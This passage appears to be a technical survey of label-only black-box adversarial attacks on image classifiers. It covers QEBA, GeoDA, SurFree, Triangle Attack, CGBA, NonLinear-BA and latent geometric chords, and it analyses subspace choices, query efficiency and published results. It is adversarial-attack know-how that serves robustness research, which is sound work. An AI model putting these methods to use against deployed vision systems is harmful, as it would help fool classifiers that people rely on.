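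### Why didn't learned patterns beat fixed ones?

QEBA-I, which chooses its subspace by PCA, showed no lead on ImageNet and was the weakest variant in six of Zhang and colleagues' eight comparisons, even though PCA should have an advantage. No other subspace of the same size captures a larger share of the total squared length of the gradients PCA is given, and on a flat boundary the saving in queries depends on exactly that share.

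Li and colleagues suggest that they had too few gradients for PCA. They used 280,000, fewer than two for each of the 150,528 dimensions. Even if the gradients were pure noise, spread evenly over all directions, PCA on a sample of this size would find directions with about three times the average energy. Those directions would fit chance patterns in the sample and be no use on a new picture. Real gradients have structure, but PCA can't distinguish their weaker components from these chance patterns. The cosine patterns are fixed, so they need no data and can't overfit.

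The number of gradients is uncertain because Li and colleagues write that the 280,000 images came from the ImageNet validation set, but the standard validation set contains only 50,000. With 50,000 gradients, PCA could have spanned at most a third of the dimensions.

The gradients also came from different networks than the one under attack, and apparently from ordinary pictures. QEBA needs the normal to one ResNet-18's decision boundary, at a point that in the early rounds is a blend of two unrelated photographs. Averaging over five networks removes much of what is specific to each. A subspace can therefore fit the collected gradients very well and still capture less of the normals QEBA needs.

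Even with unlimited data from the right network, PCA might improve little on cosines. If gradients have the same statistics everywhere in the picture, so that a given pattern is as likely in one corner as in another, the principal components are approximately waves, sorted by how much energy the gradients have at each frequency. PCA would then recover the cosine patterns, and could improve on a square block only by choosing a better mix of frequencies and colours.

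Learned patterns should help more where position matters. CelebA portraits place the face in roughly the same place, and a classifier that detects an open mouth probably responds most strongly to the area around the mouth. QEBA-I had its best results on CelebA, leading the other variants by 12 and 16 points on the ResNeXt. But MNIST digits are centred too, and QEBA-I did worst on MNIST, so position can't be the whole explanation.

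QEBA-I also doesn't use PCA's ranking of components by strength. It samples all 9,408 with equal weight, including weak ones that the data barely determine. Giving the strong components more weight would reduce the damage from the unreliable ones.

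## What does the restriction do for GeoDA and SurFree?

A low-frequency subspace reduces the ℓ2 norm of GeoDA's perturbations by about 30% after 1,000 queries, but by only 5% after 20,000. SurFree also benefits from low-frequency patterns, mainly when it builds them inside small tiles rather than across the whole image. Both attacks rely on the decision boundary being nearly flat. GeoDA estimates the normal to the boundary and moves along it from the original image, while SurFree uses no queries to estimate the normal.

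### What GeoDA's average converges to

GeoDA treats the boundary near its current boundary point as a plane with unit normal w. It tests that plane with random samples η. These come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which sets how strongly the samples vary in each direction. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, every colour value varies independently and the samples fill the whole space.

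To restrict the samples, Rahmati and colleagues take m low-frequency DCT patterns s₁, …, sₘ, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, and set

Σ = (1/m)(s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₘsₘᵀ)

This matrix has rank m. The samples vary equally along each of the m patterns and not at all in directions perpendicular to all of them. Drawing from this Gaussian amounts to giving each pattern a random weight and adding up the weighted patterns, as QEBA-F does.

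GeoDA then averages the samples, reversing the sign of those that left the label correct. With enough samples, the average approaches c₁Σw, where c₁ is a positive number. This follows from two facts:

- A label depends on a sample only through t = wᵀη, the sample's component along the normal.
- Among bell-curve samples with the same t, the average sample is tΣw / (wᵀΣw), which is a multiple of Σw.

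After the sign reversal, t is never negative. All these averages therefore point the same way along Σw, and so does the overall average.

In the full space, Σw is parallel to w. For any other full-rank Σ, the attacker could recover w by multiplying the average by the inverse of Σ. The low-rank Σ has no inverse, and Σw is the projection of w onto the m patterns, divided by m.

If the patterns are the first two coordinate directions, the earlier normal w = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) gives Σw = (0.24, 0.18, 0), and more queries can't recover the third coordinate.

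A covariance matrix can also favour some directions without excluding the rest. Rahmati and colleagues set Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ, where g is a direction from a surrogate classifier. This matrix has full rank whenever β is above zero. Giving high frequencies a small variance instead of none would also keep the whole normal recoverable, but they didn't test this.

### From the estimate to the next picture

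GeoDA returns to the original image and moves along the estimated normal until the label changes, whereas HopSkipJump steps from its current image. If the boundary is a plane at distance h from the original and the estimate has cosine c with the true normal, GeoDA reaches the boundary at distance h/c, so doubling the cosine halves the perturbation.

Rahmati and colleagues compared three schedules for GeoDA and got the worst results when they used the whole query budget in a single round. If the boundary were an exact plane, a single round would be best, because the normal would be the same everywhere and one long estimate would be the most accurate. The boundary's slight curvature evidently matters, and later rounds help by measuring the normal closer to the original image.

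The GeoDA paper proves that each round should use λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before, where λ is the factor by which the error from curvature shrinks per round. The paper uses λ = 0.6, which makes the ratio about 1.41 and gives the last round roughly 30% of all queries.

### Why the ℓ2 gain fades

Rahmati and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 350 ImageNet images. The table gives the median ℓ2 norms and the ratio a flat boundary would produce.

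| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA, full space | GeoDA, subspace | Full space ÷ subspace | Ratio on a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.56 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 1.44 | 1.44 (fitted) |
| 5,000 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 20,000 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

GeoDA was already ahead of HopSkipJump in the full space, so the subspace explains only part of its lead.

The last column uses the earlier formulas for an estimate's cosine, which include the ceiling that a subspace imposes. It assumes that only the last round counts and that the subspace has 5,625 dimensions, or 1/27 of the full space, which is the setting *SurFree* gives for GeoDA. Matching the measured ratio at 1,000 queries then requires a captured share γ of about 0.28, and the other two predictions follow from that value. They fall in the same way as the measured ratios. As the estimates improve, the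 subspace version loses more accuracy from the missing part of the normal.

The flat-boundary model doesn't explain the absolute numbers as well. Under the model, the cosine in the subspace should rise by a factor of about 3.3 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, but the median norm fell by a factor of 8.

There are also reasons to doubt the published values at large budgets. An appendix table in the same paper gives 11.76, 3.35 and 1.06 as the ResNet-50 results after 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, so one set of query counts must be wrong. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 images and got medians of 8.41, 3.54 and 2.20 for GeoDA in the subspace. Their result agrees with the original at 1,000 queries but is more than twice as large at 20,000. Their HopSkipJump results stayed close to the older ones throughout. Unfamiliarity with GeoDA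 is an unlikely cause of the discrepancy, because Rahmati worked on both papers.

In the new run, GeoDA's median fell by a factor of 3.8 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, much closer to the flat-boundary prediction. HopSkipJump, which used no subspace, matched GeoDA's median at 7,500 queries and had a lower median, 1.79, at 20,000. The new run didn't include GeoDA in the full space, so it doesn't show how much of the late slowdown comes from the subspace.

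### Why doesn't the ℓ∞ gain fade?

When GeoDA minimises the ℓ∞ norm, it keeps only the signs of the estimated normal and moves every colour value up or down by the same amount r. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of r√d, or 388r, so it can be compared with the previous table.

| Queries | ℓ∞, full space | ℓ∞, subspace | Full space ÷ subspace | Equivalent ℓ2, full space | Equivalent ℓ2, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
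| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 8.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Rounding makes the last ratio uncertain, but it is at least 2.4, so the subspace keeps its advantage.

The subspace's advantage seems to arise when GeoDA takes signs. At 20,000 queries, the ℓ2 version produced nearly equal norms in the full space (1.06) and the subspace (1.01). Taking signs more than tripled the full-space norm, to 3.5, but raised the subspace norm by only about 15%. If the estimation noise were Gaussian and larger than the signal at every pixel, taking signs would increase both norms by the same factor, about 1.25.

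One possible reason is that a few pixels account for much of the true normal. The ℓ2 version benefits because those pixels stand out in the estimate and get larger changes. The ℓ∞ version must change every pixel by the same amount, including the many whose estimated sign is little better than chance. Projecting the normal onto smooth patterns spreads each strong pixel over its neighbours, which makes the entries more even, so taking signs loses less. This would also explain why the loss from taking signs in the full space grew with the budget, from a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 and then 3.3, since strong pixels stand out more as the estimate improves.

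The sign step also takes the perturbation out of the subspace. Reducing a smooth pattern to its signs creates sharp edges between its light and dark areas, and sharp edges contain high frequencies. GeoDA's ℓ∞ version is therefore not strictly subject to the lower limit on distortion that a subspace imposes. But these edges follow the shapes of the coarse estimate, and there is no particular reason to expect them to match the fine part of the normal, so this probably explains less of the difference between the two norms. Rahmati and colleagues don't discuss that difference, and no experiment in their paper separates these explanations.

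### SurFree's circle

SurFree tries one random direction at a time. Let u be the unit vector from the original image x₀ to the current boundary point, D the distance between them, and v a random unit vector perpendicular to u. SurFree searches the plane through x₀ spanned by u and v for an adversarial image closer to x₀.

If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line through the current point. The nearest point on that line is the foot of the perpendicular from the original. SurFree doesn't know which way the line tilts, but the foot always forms a right angle with the original and the current point. By Thales' theorem, all points with this property lie on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point. The search therefore has only one unknown, the angle θ:

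z(θ) = x₀ + D cos θ (u cos θ + v sin θ)

The distance from the original to z(θ) is D cos θ, so larger angles give smaller perturbations. When the boundary is flat, an attack that succeeds at one angle also succeeds at every smaller angle on the same side, which makes binary search possible.

SurFree begins with angles of 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, in that order. If all six fail, it drops the direction, draws a new one and reduces the range of angles by 2%. If one succeeds, it uses up to ten more queries to refine the angle, then widens the range by about 2%. Each new direction is perpendicular to the last 100, so the attack doesn't repeat itself.

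In the earlier two-dimensional example, the current picture is at (3, 1) and the boundary is at height 1. The test at 30 degrees lands at (1.8, 2.0) and succeeds. The refinement covers only the next 10 degrees and ends near (1.3, 2.1), which reduces the distance from 3.2 to 2.4. The ideal angle would have been 72 degrees, at (0, 1).

In 150,528 dimensions, the ideal angles are much smaller. With the boundary 1 unit away and the picture at a distance of 50, the ideal angle for a typical full-space direction is about 7 degrees, which reduces the distance only to 49.6. The smallest angle in SurFree's first round of tests is 10 degrees, so a typical direction fails until the attack has narrowed its range. A subspace that doubles the direction's component along the normal raises the ideal angle to about 14 degrees, so typical directions can succeed from the start.

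### Directions shaped like the picture

SurFree draws its random directions from cosine patterns in four steps:

1. Transform the original picture with the DCT to get its coefficients.
2. For each coefficient in the low-frequency part, draw −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances. Set all other coefficients to zero.
3. Multiply each draw by A(|X|), where X is the picture's own coefficient for that pattern and A is a function that doesn't decrease.
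4. Transform the result back into pixels and rescale it to length 1.

Step 3 makes the perturbation resemble the picture, so it is stronger in textured areas. This idea comes from watermarking, the practice of hiding an identifying mark in an image, where strong texture helps conceal changes. *SurFree* tests three choices of A: a constant, which ignores the picture; A(x) = x, which varies in proportion to it; and the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly proportional for small values and levels off at 1.

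For example, a row of four pixels with values (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4) has 1.20 and 0.41 as its two coarsest coefficients. If the random draws are 1 and −1, multiplying them by the hyperbolic tangents of these coefficients gives weights of 0.83 and −0.39, and the perturbation is (0.16, 0.31, 0.52, 0.67) before rescaling. With a constant A, both waves would have the same strength.

Liu and colleagues' starting direction also imitates the picture's spectrum, but it uses one value for each frequency across the whole picture, whereas SurFree scales each coefficient separately.

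### Tiles or the whole frame?

The DCT can be applied to the whole image, as in GeoDA and QEBA, or separately to each block of 8 × 8 pixels, as in JPEG. The table gives the mean ℓ2 norms from *SurFree*'s comparison on ImageNet.

| Patterns | Function A | Kept | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | – | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Full frame | Constant | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
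| Full frame | Constant | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| Tiles | Constant | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| Tiles | Constant | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| Tiles | A(x) = x | 50% | 20.11 | 11.96 |
| Tiles | A(x) = x | 25% | 20.29 | 12.22 |
| Tiles | Hyperbolic tangent | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| Tiles | Hyperbolic tangent | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

At 1,000 queries, keeping half of the full-frame patterns reduced the mean norm by 11% compared with single pixels, but keeping a quarter increased it by 23%. Every tile setting gave a much lower mean norm than either.

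*SurFree* states that keeping 25% always gave larger perturbations than keeping 50%. This is true for the full frame and for the tiles shaped like the picture, but not for the unshaped tiles, where 25% was better at both budgets and had the lowest norm in the table at 1,000 queries. The attack's standard setting, 50% of the tile patterns with the hyperbolic tangent, was best at 100 queries.

With tiles, each pattern changes only 64 pixels in one colour instead of covering the whole picture. Neighbouring tiles also get unrelated weights, so the perturbation changes abruptly at their edges. These jumps add fine detail that a full-frame low-frequency block excludes.

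*SurFree* attributes the improvement to a better compromise between precision in space and in frequency. This doesn't explain the results with a constant A, because a random draw then mixes patterns from all the tiles at the same average strength, and the perturbation covers the whole picture evenly. Shaping A concentrates the perturbation in some tiles, but at 1,000 queries and 50% kept, the hyperbolic tangent lowered the norm by only 4%, and the proportional function raised it.

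On a flat boundary, the tiles could perform better at the same kept fraction only by capturing more of the normal. *SurFree* doesn't measure how much of the normal they capture, and the comparison doesn't include other tile sizes, which would show whether the edges help.

The kept fraction is also ambiguous. The paper defines it as the fraction of coefficients but describes QEBA's setting as 25%. QEBA keeps a quarter of each side, which is only a sixteenth of the coefficients. Reza and colleagues likewise describe SurFree's default as half of each side, which is a quarter of the coefficients.

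The flat-boundary equation favours this reading. By that equation, an attack's progress is the increase in 1/D², and keeping half of all directions can at most double that progress. Between 100 and 1,000 queries, the unshaped tiles at "50%" progressed about three times as fast as single pixels. That would be possible if the attack kept a quarter of the coefficients, because the limit would then be a factor of four. The calculation is rough because it applies the equation to averages over many pictures.

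If "25%" means a quarter of each side, the full-frame setting that performed so badly used the same 56 × 56 block as QEBA-F. By the same calculation, the block would have captured only about 0.2 of the normal, compared with the 0.5 that Li and colleagues report. Reza and colleagues found a smaller loss when they varied SurFree's subspace on 100 images. Its median at 1,000 queries was 8.93 with three quarters of each side, 8.44 with half and 9.88 with a quarter. SurFree therefore seems to gain little from small subspaces, but a penalty as large as the one in *SurFree*'s table has not been replicated.

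### SurFree against QEBA, GeoDA and HopSkipJump

*SurFree* compares the four attacks on a ResNet-18 with 350 ImageNet pictures, all starting from the same adversarial picture. HopSkipJump works without a subspace. The table shows the share of pictures for which each attack got below a given ℓ2 norm.

| ℓ2 limit | Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
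| 10 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

SurFree's lead is clearest at 500 queries, where it is 12 points ahead of QEBA at the limit of 10, or about 3.3 standard errors if the two rates are independent. By 2,000 queries, it leads GeoDA by 3 points, which is less than one standard error.

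SurFree's early lead comes partly from timing. It can improve the picture after a handful of queries, while the other three attacks leave the picture unchanged as they collect samples and reduce distortion only at the end of each round. SurFree also led when it used full-frame patterns instead of tiles, though only for about the first 800 queries, so the tiles aren't the only reason for its early lead.

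QEBA overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, the mean ℓ2 norms were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA. This version of HopSkipJump used 10 samples in its first estimate instead of the usual 100. GeoDA finished behind an attack that used no subspace, as it did in Reza and colleagues' later run.

### Triangle Attack

*Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) changes SurFree's search by working directly on the DCT coefficients, using only the lowest 10% of frequencies, and by not returning to the boundary after each step.

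The original, the current picture and the next picture form a triangle, with angle β at the original and angle α at the next picture. By the law of sines, the distance to the original is multiplied by sin(α + β) / sin α. When α is 90 degrees, this factor is cos β and the next picture lies on SurFree's circle. Triangle Attack starts with α at 90 degrees and keeps it within about 6 degrees of that value, increasing it slightly after a success and decreasing it after a failure. A larger α gives a smaller perturbation for the same β but makes success less likely.

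Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with 200 pictures and 1,000 queries. The limits below are ℓ2 equivalents of the error limits they used.

| Search space | ℓ2 below 19.4 | ℓ2 below 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17.5% | 3.0% |
| All DCT coefficients | 85.0% | 25.5% |
| Lowest 10% of frequencies | 94.0% | 51.5% |

Restricting the search to low frequencies doubled the success rate at the stricter limit. This comparison isolates the effect of the restriction because both versions search among DCT coefficients and differ only in which ones they may change.

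The DCT preserves lengths and angles and removes nothing by itself, so the large gap between pixels and all DCT coefficients needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues give each random direction a dimension of 3, which seems to mean that it has only three nonzero entries. Such a direction changes three colour values in pixel space, but among DCT coefficients it adds three waves that cover the whole picture, which are far more likely to affect a classifier's output.

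At the stricter limit, SurFree succeeded on 36.0% of pictures and GeoDA on 30.5%. Triangle Attack loses this lead with larger query budgets. Wang and colleagues report that its success rate didn't exceed 60% within 10,000 queries, and they recommend it for the early stage of an attack. When they added QEBA's normal estimates after 2,000 queries, the combined attack reached 95% with 7,000 queries, while the best older attack needed 9,000 to reach 92%.

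### CGBA

Reza and colleagues' attack, CGBA, combines SurFree's circle with an estimate of the normal. In each round it averages signed samples from the coarsest 56 × 56 cosine patterns in each colour channel, the same subspace as QEBA-F. It then searches the half of the circle that lies on the estimate's side of the line to the original. GeoDA depends entirely on its latest estimate, but CGBA can't end a round farther from the original than it began, because every point on the circle is at least as close to the original as the current picture is.

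These are the median ℓ2 norms for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 pictures:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

CGBA also draws its samples from a small subspace, so the restriction alone can't explain why Triangle Attack stalls near 5.

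A smaller subspace helped CGBA but not SurFree. When Reza and colleagues reduced the kept low-frequency part from three quarters of each side to one quarter, CGBA's median at 1,000 queries fell from 10.49 to 5.29, while SurFree's rose from 8.93 to 9.88. The flat-boundary model doesn't predict this difference, because under that model a subspace should speed up averaged estimates and single directions by the same factor. SurFree's shaping may explain some of the difference. If the runs used the standard setting, SurFree already gave high frequencies little weight, so removing them would have had less effect.

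Reza and colleagues use a variant called CGBA-H for targeted attacks, where they found a more sharply curved boundary and a narrower successful region. It moves along the circle only until it finds a successful picture, then searches straight towards the original. After 20,000 queries, its median was 4.03, compared with 7.99 for HopSkipJump. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, keeps CGBA's cosine patterns but replaces part of the circular search path with a curve that adapts to the boundary's estimated curvature.

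## Can a trained generator supply better directions than fixed cosine patterns?

A trained generator sometimes supplies better directions than fixed cosine patterns, but there is no good evidence that it does so in general. The gains are clearest for portraits, where the classifier's gradients follow a simple pattern. Published results conflict for photographs of varied subjects. A generator also needs training data and, in some attacks, several reference classifiers, while cosine patterns need neither.

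### From a short code to a full-size perturbation

A decoder is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a full-size picture. There are three common ways to train one:

- An autoencoder (AE) consists of an encoder, which compresses each training picture into a latent vector, and a decoder, which learns to rebuild the picture from it.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) also pushes the latent vectors towards a bell curve, so that random ones decode into something like the training data.
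- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. It trains a generator, which does the decoder's job, against a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real training data.

A label-only attack can use a decoder f in place of QEBA's list of patterns. It draws a random latent vector v, adds δf(v) to the boundary point and submits the result. After B queries, it averages the outputs f(v), each multiplied by its usual sign.

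If the decoder is linear, this is QEBA, because f(v) is then a weighted sum of fixed patterns. A neural network decoder can be nonlinear. Suppose the latent vector is a single number and the picture has four pixels. A linear decoder that turns 1 into (1, 1, 0, 0) must turn −1 into (−1, −1, 0, 0), but a neural network might turn −1 into (0, 0, 1, −1). Averages of its outputs can then point anywhere in a plane, although the latent space has one dimension. A nonlinear decoder can therefore exceed the limit that γ sets for a linear subspace of the same n, but the attack must then estimate more directions from the labels.

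Some attacks use a decoder to generate the whole adversarial image rather than a perturbation to add to the original. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) runs HopSkipJump in the latent space of a StyleGAN2 model that generates faces. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also decodes whole images, but it follows a surrogate classifier's gradient and isn't a label-only attack.

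### Training a decoder on gradients

NonLinear-BA, QEBA's successor, generates perturbations with trained decoders. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* trains them on the gradients of five reference networks, so that their outputs resemble the gradient the attack has to estimate. The training set has 500,000 gradients for ImageNet and CelebA (100,000 from each network), 250,000 for CIFAR-10, and 300,000 for MNIST.

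The AE and the VAE each have a latent vector of 48 × 14 × 14 = 9,408 numbers, the same as the number of patterns in QEBA. The paper doesn't give the GAN's latent size for ImageNet or CelebA.

The main text uses latent vectors of length 1, but the pseudocode draws them from a standard Gaussian, which gives a typical length of √9,408 ≈ 97. The VAE learns to decode the longer vectors. Vectors of length 1 all lie near the centre of its latent space, so their outputs probably vary much less than real gradients do.

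### What happens to the bound when the decoder bends?

The NonLinear-BA paper extends QEBA's theorem to curved maps. Let z₀ be the latent point that corresponds to the boundary point, and let J be the derivative of f there, so that a small latent step u moves the picture by about Ju. The lower bound on the expected cosine is

(2(1 − ω²/‖Jᵀ∇S‖²)^((n−1)/2) − 1) × cₙ√(B/n) × ‖Jᵀ∇S‖ / (L_f‖∇S‖)

The upper bound is cₙ√(B/n) × ‖Jᵀ∇S‖ / (l_f‖∇S‖). L_f is a limit on how much the decoder can stretch a step, and l_f is the smallest factor by which J stretches one. For QEBA's perpendicular patterns, L_f and l_f both equal 1, and the last fraction is γ. If a decoder stretches some directions far more than others, the gap between the bounds is wide and the theorem is less informative.

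The term ω measures how much curvature can interfere with the labels:

ω = δ(½β_f L_S + ½β_S L_f² + ½δβ_f β_S L_f + ⅛δ²β_f² β_S)

β_S and β_f limit how fast the slopes of S and f can change, and L_S limits the steepness of S. For a linear map β_f is 0, and only the second term remains. With QEBA's patterns, this gives the bound with the projected slope γ‖∇S‖, which is the correction that the QEBA paper's version needed.

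A curved decoder adds three positive terms to ω, so its lower bound is worse than that of a linear map with the same J, L_f and l_f. But the paper also proves that for every linear map, some curved map has a smaller ω and hence a better lower bound. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, explains that NonLinear-BA can outperform QEBA and HopSkipJump because its lower bound is higher.

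The proof doesn't support that explanation. It constructs the map

f′(z₀ + u) = f(z₀) + (1 − ½α‖u‖)Ju

where α is a positive constant. Every sample has the same latent step length δ, so the map shrinks every perturbation by the same factor, 1 − ½αδ. A linear attack could submit exactly the same pictures by choosing a smaller δ. A second construction in the paper bends each sample towards the true gradient, which the attacker would have to know already. The paper acknowledges that no method with a guarantee can find a good curved map, and presents its trained networks as heuristics.

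To apply the theorem to the attack, the paper also assumes that the decoder is nearly linear for latent vectors of length up to 1. If so, NonLinear-BA is close to a linear attack with learned patterns, and any advantage over QEBA must come from the patterns it learned.

### NonLinear-BA against QEBA and HopSkipJump

The experiments tested the attacks on a ResNet-18 for each of the four datasets, with 50 image pairs per dataset. The AE and VAE versions beat HopSkipJump on all four and beat QEBA "in many cases". The results are plotted as curves without error bars, so small differences between the curves are uncertain.

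The GAN did best on CelebA's open-mouth task, where it reached an MSE of 0.0001 within a few hundred queries. The other subspace attacks needed more than 1,000 queries, and HopSkipJump needed more than 10,000. The table gives the MSE for one CelebA pair, in units of 0.0001.

| Attack | 135 queries | 252 queries | 603 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 224 | 140 | 72 |
| QEBA-S | 70 | 28 | 8.6 |
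| QEBA-F | 110 | 41 | 11.1 |
| QEBA-I | 60 | 28 | 10.3 |
| NonLinear-BA, AE | 60 | 25 | 8.5 |
| NonLinear-BA, VAE | 64 | 23 | 5.4 |
| NonLinear-BA, GAN | 12 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

On datasets with more complex gradients, the GAN version stopped improving after relatively few queries. The NonLinear-BA paper suggests unstable GAN training as the cause. Another possible reason is that the GAN produces too little variety, so it behaves like a very small subspace. The distortion would then fall quickly at first if the subspace captured much of the normal, but stop falling while still high. On CelebA, a few patterns around the mouth might capture most of the normal.

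The paper's attack on Face++ used three decoders trained on the gradients of ImageNet classifiers. The attackers knew neither the service's architecture nor its training data. Despite this mismatch, all three decoders, like QEBA, had a lower average MSE than HopSkipJump. They improved faster than QEBA at first, but QEBA's untrained patterns caught up within 2,500 queries, and the decoders ended with slightly larger perturbations.

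### What does a generator of whole pictures lose?

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues against searching among decoded pictures for two reasons. First, the latent dimension k is much smaller than d, which leaves too few directions to move in, so the decoder may be unable to produce an adversarial picture close to the original. Second, the decoder loses fine detail, so the decoded picture differs from the original even before the attack changes anything.

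The earlier row of four pixels illustrates the second argument. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two coarsest waves. It turns (9, 7, 4, 4) into (8.7, 7.1, 4.9, 3.3), which is 1.17 away from the original. If the attack then needs a change of length 0.3 along wave 1, the decoded row ends up 1.21 away from the original. Most of that distance is reconstruction error, which does not help the attack.

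Results on face pictures fit this argument. Khine and colleagues compare attacks on a gender classifier by LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical pictures. Na and colleagues' attack had the lowest LPIPS after 1,000 queries, at 0.052, but this had fallen only to 0.037 after 10,000. HopSkipJump's LPIPS fell from 0.340 to 0.068 between the same two points. Na and colleagues also say their attack is stronger in the early stage, and suggest combining it with a pixel-space attack.

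### Adding the difference to the original

The remedy, called latent geometric chords (LGC), is to decode two latent vectors and add only the difference between the results to the original. The attack uses an encoder E and a decoder G, and works like this:

1. Encode the original x₀ as z = E(x₀), and call this latent vector z_s.
2. To test another latent vector z, submit x₀ + G(z) − G(z_s), with colour values clipped to the valid range.
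3. At a boundary point, test 30√t random latent perturbations in round t, and average them with signs to estimate a normal in latent space.
4. Search CGBA's semicircle in latent space, between z_s and the current boundary point, and repeat from there.

In the four-pixel example, the difference between the two decoded rows is (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2). Adding it to the original gives (9.2, 7.1, 3.9, 3.8), which is only 0.3 from the original. Both decoded rows contain the reconstruction error, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

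Khine and colleagues claim that this also expands the search space to as many as 2k dimensions, but their theorem proves only that the set of differences G(y) − G(x), over all pairs of latent vectors, has dimension at most 2k. This upper limit doesn't show that the dimension exceeds k. Also, the attack on a given picture always subtracts the same G(z_s), so its differences are the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant, which doesn't change their dimension. The remedy makes the set of reachable pictures include the original, but the first argument, about too few directions, still applies.

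For small changes, the decoder is nearly linear, so LGC resembles a subspace attack whose patterns depend on the image. The h/γ limit for a flat boundary should therefore apply to LGC too. LGC also shortens the distance in latent space, and the smallest latent change is not necessarily the smallest pixel change.

The paper shows the effect of adding the difference only in pictures. Without this step, the images are blurred and their colours distorted. The paper does not report the ℓ2 norm with and without the step, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

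### LGC's distortion at each budget

These are the median ℓ2 norms for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures per classifier. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Classifier | Queries | HopSkipJump | CGBA | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 23.87 | 19.86 | 4.54 |
| | 5,000 | 5.84 | 9.42 | 1.99 |
| | 10,000 | 3.41 | 5.32 | 1.77 |
| VGG16 | 1,000 | 7.86 | 9.02 | 9.13 |
| | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.62 | 3.06 |
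| | 10,000 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 2.46 |
| ViT | 1,000 | 24.26 | 10.10 | 8.85 |
| | 5,000 | 5.88 | 2.24 | 3.45 |
| | 10,000 | 3.75 | 1.40 | 2.88 |

LGC won by a wide margin on the ResNet-50, but was behind CGBA on the other two classifiers at 5,000 queries. LGC-H, a variant with a different search path, did better on VGG16, with medians of 2.11 at 5,000 queries and 1.83 at 10,000, though CGBA still had the lowest median at 10,000. Between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, LGC's medians fell by only 11% to 20%, while CGBA's fell by 38% to 46%. A low captured share would produce this kind of slowdown.

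CGBA samples low-frequency cosine patterns, so the comparison is between learned and fixed directions in much the same search. On the ViT, the fixed patterns performed better at larger budgets.

The CGBA baseline is suspiciously weak on the ResNet-50. Its median at 1,000 queries is more than three times the one Reza and colleagues reported for this architecture, and its median at 5,000 is more than six times theirs. Compared with those older CGBA results, LGC would do better at 1,000 queries but worse at 5,000. HopSkipJump's medians are also higher than in the older paper, though by less. Different network weights or starting points might explain part of the gap.

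In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, LGC's mean ℓ2 perturbation after 10,000 queries was 12.8, about 1.7 times smaller than the 21.6 of HopSkipJump, the strongest baseline. Khine and colleagues report a sixfold smaller perturbation than the best earlier attacks, which matches the comparison with CGBA, whose mean was 77.9. CGBA-H, the variant meant for targeted attacks, had a mean of 50.4.

LGC starts its targeted attack by encoding an image of the target class, after subtracting the original's reconstruction error. If the result isn't classified as that class, the attack adjusts the latent vector with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. These steps need a classifier's gradient, and the paper doesn't identify the classifier. If it was the model under attack, the runs that used these steps weren't label-only.

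LGC's perturbations may be less visible than CGBA's at a given ℓ2 norm. On the ViT at 10,000 queries, LGC had a larger mean norm (3.10 against 1.71) but scored slightly better on structural similarity, or SSIM (0.996 against 0.993). SSIM measures visual likeness and is 1 for identical pictures, so neither attack changed the pictures much by this measure.

### What the training costs

Published query counts leave out the work of training a decoder, because training doesn't query the target. NonLinear-BA needs reference networks for a related task and hundreds of thousands of their gradients. An attacker with five good reference networks could also use their gradients directly in the attack, as Brunner and colleagues did with a surrogate's. Comparing NonLinear-BA only with attacks that have no reference networks therefore doesn't show that training a decoder is the best way to use those networks.

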